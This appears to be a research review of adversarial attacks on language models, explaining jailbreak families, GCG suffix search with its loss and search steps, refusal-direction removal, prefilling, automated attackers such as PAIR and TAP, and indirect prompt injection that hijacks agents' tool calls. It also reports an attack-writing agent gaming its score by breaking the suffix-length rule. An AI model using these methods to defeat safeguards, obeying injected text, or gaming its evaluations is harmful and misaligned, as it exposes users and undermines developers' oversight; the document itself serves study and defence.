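# Adversarial attacks on large language models: jailbreaks, adversarial suffixes and prompt injection

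## What are these attacks, and why do they work on trained models?

An adversarial attack on a large language model is text that makes the model act against its developer's rules or its user's interests. People write some of these texts by hand and use search programs to find others. Many models now also work as agents that read email, browse the web and run code, so a successful attack can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

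A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Pretraining on a large amount of text gives the model its knowledge and fluency. Developers then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. If a user asks for help with a burglary, this safety training makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely and those that begin a set of instructions very unlikely, but it doesn't remove the knowledge needed to write the instructions.

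The model reads more than the user's words. The operator (the company that builds a product on the model) supplies a system prompt with standing instructions, and the software may add a web page, a file or the output of a tool. A chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens, joins all of this into one sequence. The markers show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give the operator's words more weight than a web page's. But the same network processes every token, and the model relies only on its training to distinguish text it should obey from text it should just read.

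### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. For example, a pupil might get insults from a homework helper trained never to write them by asking for a rude pirate's lines in a school play. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. A recipe page might carry a hidden line telling any AI assistant to praise a certain brand of flour, so that a user who wanted a summary gets an advertisement. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish added to a prompt, and it can be used in either attack. The pupil could add one to a plain request for insults to turn a refusal into an answer, and the owner of the recipe page could add one to the line about flour.

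The categories overlap. In a survey that classifies 116 jailbreak attacks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate how an attack enters from what it aims to do. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy. By that rule, the flour advertisement is not a jailbreak, but a web page that got an agent to write malware would be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

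These attacks are related to adversarial examples, an older kind of attack on image classifiers. Research had shown for a decade that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point out that a jailbreak draws out something the model can do, whereas an adversarial example causes an error. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable, and one text often works on many requests. Automated search is harder over text than over images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but must replace a whole token. AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), the call for papers for a NeurIPS conference workshop on 14 December 2024, lists adversarial threats to large multimodal models first among its topics. These models handle images as well as text.

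An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, meaning they hold the weights and can compute gradients, read activations and edit the model. A hosted model gives only black-box access. Some services return output scores, which are the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An attacker can use these to tell whether a change to the prompt has brought the model closer to complying, even while it still refuses. Other services return only text. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker with this weakest form of access, who uses a chat window and cannot alter the system prompt or the message history.

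### How researchers count a success

The simplest judge checks each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) added a second judge, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, because matching phrases cannot detect whether a reply is coherent or harmful. For example, phrase matching counts gibberish as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, and it counts a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway.

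Model judges assess meaning, but their verdicts depend on the policy in their prompt and on a cut-off score. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran two model judges on every answer and counted an attack as successful only when both rated the answer as strong help with the harmful request. Human judges cost the most. Wei and colleagues labelled about 5,500 outputs by hand because many were encoded or full of errors, and used the label "unclear" for replies that were neither a refusal nor an answer.

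Some of the disagreement comes from how papers define a successful attack, so their success rates are seldom comparable. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, were stricter. If the question was how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), they counted a reply that only explained the concept as a failed attack.

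### Jailbreaks written by hand

Hand-written jailbreaks fall into a few families. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who is exempt from the rules. In persuasion, the attacker gives a reason to comply, such as a claimed profession or a research purpose. Attackers can also disguise the request in a form that safety training may not have covered, such as a cipher, another language or a piece of code to complete. Finally, they can spread the request over many turns of a conversation so that each step looks innocent.

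Shen and colleagues' "Do Anything Now" study covers 15,140 prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 groups of near-copies. The oldest and most widespread group descended from "DAN", short for "do anything now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character not bound by its maker's policies. Prompts in later groups claimed special privileges such as a developer mode, deceived the model about its situation, or placed the request in a fictional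 world.

To measure the harm, they took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined each prompt with 30 questions from each of 13 forbidden areas. They tested every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples, on six models available at the time. On GPT-3.5 the prompts succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on average, and five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. The forbidden areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often supplied on request.

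OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of about 71% of the prompts to below 10%. But the fix was brittle, and when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. These results for particular prompts are now out of date, and current models refuse plain harmful requests far more reliably. However, Mia and colleagues found in their own tests that a model can reliably refuse plain requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

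### Competing objectives and gaps in safety training

Three explanations of this weakness have received the most study. One concerns the goals of training, another the probabilities of output tokens, and the third the activations inside the network, so more than one can be right about the same attack.

Wei and colleagues explain these attacks in terms of the goals of training. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions about style, and a refusal is unlikely to follow a cheerful opening. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, places claims that a request is for education or research in the same category, which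 would explain why persuasion works too.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests by changing one ingredient at a time. On GPT-4, the cheerful opening worked for seven requests (22%) and the neutral opening "Hello!" worked for two (6%), which is weak evidence by itself. A second comparison gives stronger evidence. Rules that banned apologies and common refusal words worked for 25% of the requests, while the opposite rules worked for none.

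Their other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. The test case was Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests encoded this way. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not follow the encoding. Being able to read Base64 made GPT-4 more vulnerable, which is evidence against the hope that larger models will solve the problem by themselves.

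Training against known attacks helped only against those kinds of attack. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently learned to refuse harmful role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude. The evidence for both failure modes is indirect, because it was gathered without access to either model's weights or training data.

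### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, locate the weakness in the opening of the answer. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The second factor may stay high, in which case an attacker who gets the model past its opening tokens also gets the rest of the response.

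Researchers compared open versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. The two versions of each model differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less on later tokens. Starting the reply with an apology and a refusal was also enough to make the Llama model without safety training behave much like a safety-trained one. Its rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. An attack called prefilling does the reverse and starts the reply with harmful text. Five such tokens raised the safety-trained Llama model's rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%.

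The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained the model further on artificial examples whose answers begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that prefill five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based suffix search explained in the next section, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. So shallow training seems to account for nearly all of this model's weakness to prefilling and perhaps half of its weakness to suffixes.

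Prefilling still works on newer models. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill, in five variants each, on 50 open-weight models and 179 plainly harmful requests. On nearly all of the large recent models, close to 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one of the 115 prefills, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. The reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with 75% of requests succeeding. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks this model and OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models as the safest of 32 open models, and attributes their safety to step-by-step reasoning. But when Struppek and colleagues left GPT-OSS's reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer, a single kind of prefill worked on more than 90% of requests.

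Shallowness does not seem inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, across three models, suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. The effect persisted between the 20th and the 100th token of the answer, and the models resisted prefilling better.

### A refusal direction inside the network

At each layer a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r. They then removed the part of every activation x that lies along it:

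x′ = x − (x · r)r, with r scaled to length 1

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing one direction from a model's internal activations sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests in all 13 open chat models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Scores on most ability tests changed very little. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The removal can be made permanent by editing the weights, so an attacker with white-box access can switch off much of a model's safety training without searching for a prompt.

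The evidence linking the refusal direction to text-based attacks is weaker. In one 1.8-billion-parameter model, an adversarial suffix reduced activity along this direction to the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. The paper stresses that this result covers only one suffix on one model, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal.

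Later work has used the same intervention but identified more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that each control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The directions differed clearly, but strengthening any of them increased refusal of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

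Refusal also seems to be spread across the network. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B, and did better when they targeted every layer and token position than when they targeted only the most influential one. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that in a 320-billion-parameter model, removing the direction from any one of three groups of weights lowered refusal by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing it from all three lowered it by 0.78. Across seven benchmarks, removing the refusal direction lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points, while removing a random direction had no effect. The model still refused some requests about violence, sex and hate even after the removal of 12 directions fitted to those subjects.

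A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful even when it doesn't refuse. *Minionese* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues (2025) with showing this, and with showing that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions in a model's activations. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a small Qwen model still represented harm under prefilling. The model no longer refused, but a monitor that read its harm signal caught every harmful request in the test without a false alarm.

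Jailbreaks differ in whether they suppress the model's refusal signal, its harm signal, or both. According to *HARC* (2026), a DAN prompt suppresses only the refusal signal. PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, suppresses only the harm signal, and CodeAttack, which recasts the request as a programming task, suppresses both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals come back strongly once the model is writing its answer, but too late to change its course, as one would expect from Qi and colleagues' account.

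## How does automated search find jailbreaks, and does it still work?

A search program can use a model's output probabilities to tell which of two refused prompts came closer to working. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known search method, scores a prompt by how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing.

### How GCG builds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request x unchanged and add a suffix s of 20 tokens. They choose a target opening t, which agrees to the request and repeats its content, and define a loss:

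L(s) = −log P(t | x, s)

The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin its response with t. Once it has, it usually goes on to answer, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. The target repeats the request because, if it were a single agreeable word, the search could produce it with a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. Even the number of ways to change a single token is 640,000, too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down with gradients. A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 everywhere else. Only whole tokens are real inputs, but the loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so a computer can work out how it would change if a little weight moved from one token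 to another. One pass backwards through the model gives this estimate for every possible swap. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. At each of the 20 positions, the program shortlists the k = 256 tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to compute the true loss. The gradient is only a straight-line estimate, and replacing a whole token is a big jump.
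3. It makes the swap with the lowest true loss and starts again from the new suffix.

Over 500 steps the program scores 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates, a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible ones. Even so, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computing as an attack on an image classifier.

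To make one suffix work on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over requests j and models m:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log Pₘ(tⱼ | xⱼ, s)

The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far. The attacker needs the weights of every model used in the search, but can then try the finished suffix on models whose weights are secret.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

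Zou and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests. A single suffix built from 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models of the time. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers only one position per step, reached 35% on Llama-2. Building a separate suffix for each request worked 56% of the time on Llama-2, less often than using a shared one.

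The suffixes also transferred to hosted models. The team tried four suffixes, built on open models, on each of 388 requests and counted a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and 0% without a suffix. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why suffixes built on it worked well on OpenAI's models. Long searches overfitted. In the second half of a run, the loss on the source models levelled off, while success on other models began to fall.

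### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a defender can screen for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the average negative log-probability of a text's n tokens:

log PPL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Jain and colleagues set a filter's threshold just high enough to let through every plain AdvBench request. With GCG suffixes added, no more than 1% of the requests got past the filter on any of five models, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time stopped nearly all of them. However, the two filters also blocked an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which is too many for a public chatbot to reject outright.

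Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. Both terms were hard to lower at once. With a 20-token suffix, 32% of attacks worked and 17% passed the 10-token check. Cutting the suffix to 10 tokens raised these figures to 52% and 32%.

Attacks written in fluent prose avoid this problem. Two methods from 2023, both called AutoDAN, produce such text. Liu, Xu and colleagues' *AutoDAN* (2023) evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm. A language model rewords a hand-written jailbreak many times to create the starting population. GCG's loss measures each prompt's fitness, so the method needs output probabilities but no gradients. In each round the fittest prompts survive unchanged, while others exchange sentences and a language model rewords some of the offspring. The program also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain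 it, then replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting prompts get past perplexity filters that stop GCG completely.

The AutoDAN of Sicheng Zhu and colleagues writes new text from left to right, one token at a time. It uses gradients to find tokens that serve the attack and read naturally, which keeps perplexity low enough to pass a filter. In a test of prompt injection on two small open models, however, *TopicAttack* (2025) reports that this method and GCG both did worse than injections that lead gradually from a document's topic to the attacker's instruction.

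### Using one model to attack another

An attacker with only a chat window can't compute GCG's loss, so PAIR has its second model revise the prompt after each reply from the target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced PAIR. Twenty is far fewer than the 256,000 candidates GCG scores. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by following several lines of revision at once. The attacking model writes variants of each prompt, and the program drops any that have strayed from the topic. A third model then scores the target's replies, and only the highest-scoring branches continue.

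*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts TAP and GCG to prompt injection and compares them. The tests covered 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and chat messages. Each method searched for one wording that would work across many tasks. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%, even though only GCG had access to the model's weights. A TAP search took 2.4 hours and a GCG search took 21.9 hours.

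In a smaller test, the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens, and the success rate did not fall (about 33%, compared with 25% with gradients). The gradient therefore seems to add little for this task. The skill of the attacking model matters far more: TAP's success rate was 45.2% with GPT-5 as the attacker and 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. Safety training can also hinder the attack. Some attacking models refused to write injections, and some wrote one that warned the target not to trust it.

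GPT-5 was much harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts against GPT-5, though at least one of four independent searches succeeded on 30% of the pairings. Qwen often followed text written to look like an administrator's order. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the injections that worked on it looked like normal content, such as payment details on a bill.

### GCG on newer models

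*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that success fell steeply with model size. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded in 62.6% of attempts on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. When any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, the rates for the two smaller models rose to 93.3% and 68.7%, so a lenient test can inflate a result by about half or more. Requests for harmful code succeeded more often than AdvBench requests, at 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B.

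These figures can't show that size is the cause. The three models come from different developers, and GPT-OSS reasons before it answers. Each search also scored only about 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the original number. Cakar and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison within one family, Google's Gemma 3. They used a variant of GCG that finishes in 2.5 minutes instead of 81. It also succeeded less often as the models grew, and almost never at 12 billion parameters.

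But models of the same size can differ just as much. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. Success rates, as judged by GPT-4, ranged from 11% of requests (DeepSeek) to 94% (Mistral). The rate for Llama-2 was 40%, compared with 56% in the equivalent 2023 test. On Qwen2.5, putting the optimised tokens before the request instead of after it raised success from 45% to 60%, so testing only suffixes can make a model look safer than it is.

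Transfer now depends heavily on the model family. Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B also worked on other models. The versions built to work across tasks succeeded in 36.0% of attempts on a Qwen model eight times as large and 29.6% on one with 235 billion parameters. They succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team concludes that differences in design and training block transfer more than size does. They ran GCG only on models with four billion parameters, so we can't infer from the low figures for GPT-5 and Claude what a search with access to those models' weights would find.

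Researchers are still improving suffix search, mostly on small or older models. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide the usual 500 steps among ten short searches and continue only the best four. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. The suffixes also worked on 80.5% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 56.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so they can still transfer to hosted models. *SALSA* (2026) describes how to learn a distribution of suffixes, from which an attacker can draw many without running a new search for each request.

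### Agents that rewrite the attacks

A low success rate may reflect a weak search as much as a strong model. *Claudini* (2026) provides evidence of this. It gave a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments) the code and results of 33 published attack methods, along with a script that scores any method on a fixed computing budget. The agent repeatedly reads the results, writes a new variant and runs it. It writes the search algorithms that produce attack text, not the text itself.

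The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe and can screen a chatbot's inputs. The agent developed its methods on one harmful query. The researchers then tested them on 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these past the classifier, and the best methods from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80%.

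In another experiment, the agent developed attack methods on an abstract task, forcing three small models to output random tokens. The researchers then used its best method for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The method made the model output the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even after automated tuning. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so its improvement to the search apparently wasn't specific to one target.

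All these attacks need the target's gradients, so only a hosted model's developers can run them against it. The agent also relied heavily on earlier human work. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Most of its gains came from combining and tuning known methods. In one run, after it ran out of real improvements, it began to game the score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and trying many random seeds. This lowered the loss in training but didn't help on new queries.

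Similar work is under way on black-box attacks. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites AutoDAN-Turbo as an earlier system that reuses successful strategies. Its own system lets an agent change the attack procedures themselves. The agent starts with 47 published jailbreaks, written as runnable code, and revises and combines them based on the target's replies. A new version is kept only if it beats the old one. Revision raised the average success rate of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3%. Part of that rise could come from selection, because the same 50 requests were used to choose the versions and to measure them.

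The results on new requests are therefore more informative. With ten queries per request, Ma and colleagues report success on 100% of requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, all models from 2026. These rates can't be compared directly with TAP's 4.7% on GPT-5, because that test required the attacker to make an agent call specific tools with the right details. Still, RedDarwin is good evidence that parts of jailbreaks that no longer work can be reused in new ones that work on current models.

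### Is a jailbroken answer any good?

A jailbreak can overcome a model's refusal and still get a useless answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. The quality of harmful instructions is hard to check, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They tested eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found a consistent loss of accuracy, the "jailbreak tax", which reached 92% in mathematics.

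*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less in stronger models. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to the company's own models and measured their accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

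Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the question, so the model has to decode it before answering. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded well also tended to answer well. A GCG suffix leaves the question in plain language, and it barely reduced even the weakest model's performance.

The two papers also measure different things, since the 92% is a worst case and the 33.1% and 7.7% are averages over many jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Across their models, the loss was larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that relied mainly on recall (12.0%), which fits the large drop that Nikolić and colleagues saw in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks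 making a model's answers worse. The loss may be greater on long tasks, however. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%.

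## How does prompt injection take over an agent, and how exposed are agents now?

Prompt injection began as a trick on programs that pasted a user's text into a fixed prompt. The name comes from Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

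Willison, a software developer, compared this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query. The standard fix is to send the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately too. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. In April 2023 he added that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

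In these early examples, the attacker typed directly into the program. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead place instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, such as a web page, without ever interacting with the model. They called this indirect prompt injection and compared letting a model read such material to running a stranger's code. The planted text did not need to spell out every step, because a model given only a goal could run its own searches for evidence to support it. They also warned that injections could spread as worms if an email assistant read one in a message and sent it on to other people.

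### One request through an agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gives a harmless example in which an agent has one set of tools for booking tutors and another for tracking the user's health.

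1. The user asks for a chemistry tutoring session.
2. The model calls the booking tool.
3. The tool returns its result, which also contains the attacker's text. This text is meant to make the agent record a blood pressure of 118 over 76 and a resting heart rate of 64.
4. Without the attack, the model would now tell the user that the session is booked. Instead it calls the health tool with the attacker's numbers, and the software runs the call.

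The software worked as designed. The health tool received a well-formed call from the user's own agent, with the user's permissions, that looked just like one the user had wanted. The attacker only had to get text into a field that the agent would read. On a real tutoring site, that field might be a tutor's profile.

### Why passing AgentDojo was not enough

AgentDojo is the simulated workplace in which Hofer and colleagues compared TAP with GCG. It tests this loop by placing the attack text in a tool's output. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Instruction Override* that AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. Both checks matter because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack, and an agent under attack may still finish the user's task, giving no sign that anything went wrong.

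The original attack texts were static, and according to Kurakin and colleagues, such attacks no longer succeeded on the leading models by mid-2025. But developers can train a model against a published attack text, and a model trained to ignore one wording may still follow another.

RL-Hammer, a method from autumn 2025, trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an injection works. The method only needs to know whether each attack succeeded, so an attacker can use it on hosted models. Kurakin and colleagues report that it got injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both top models at the time. They add that attacks from this kind of training transfer reasonably well to other models but tend to resemble one another.

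Most benchmarks also test only one kind of injection, a planted order to do something unrelated to the user's task. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that corrupt the task itself. In one of their 90 cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over damaged goods, and the platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists the authorised refund as $1,074.99. If the agent accepts that figure, it still does its assigned task with the correct tool, but refunds too much. Such attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs across five models with no added defence. False claims about the rules, the available options or the current situation worked better on average than a direct request for the wrong outcome.

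*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps when it classified nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, by nine properties of an attack, such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether it tries to alter the agent's memory. Most of the benchmarks covered a small part of the possible range, and 13% of the pairings of categories appeared in none of them. When the researchers generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases to fill such gaps, some attacks that had originally failed succeeded.

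### A public competition against 13 models

People can invent attacks that no benchmark contains. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million injection attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that concentrated on indirect injection, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

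The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). In 32 of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

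Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). These averages don't show how the failures were spread across scenarios. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them and against Opus 4.5 in 13, after about 12,000 attempts on Opus. An Opus user whose work resembled one of those 13 scenarios would therefore be at more risk than the 0.5% average suggests.

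Across all the models, general ability correlated only weakly with the attack success rate, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer mattered more, and the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks much better than most others.

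To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two new ones. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, against 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. On Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus, so an attacker gains most by practising on the strongest model available. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also describes this one-way pattern.

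Some attacks were nearly universal. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The texts presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the models treated the attacker's text as privileged commands. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

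Attackers in the contest saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. But they had only one message in which to succeed, so the results do not cover attacks that build up over several turns. Most of the models ran with reasoning off, which may have made some look slightly more vulnerable. In the transfer tests, 35% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

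### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

By autumn 2026 the contest's attacks had become much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4, which found that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then asked whether a stronger attacker would do better.

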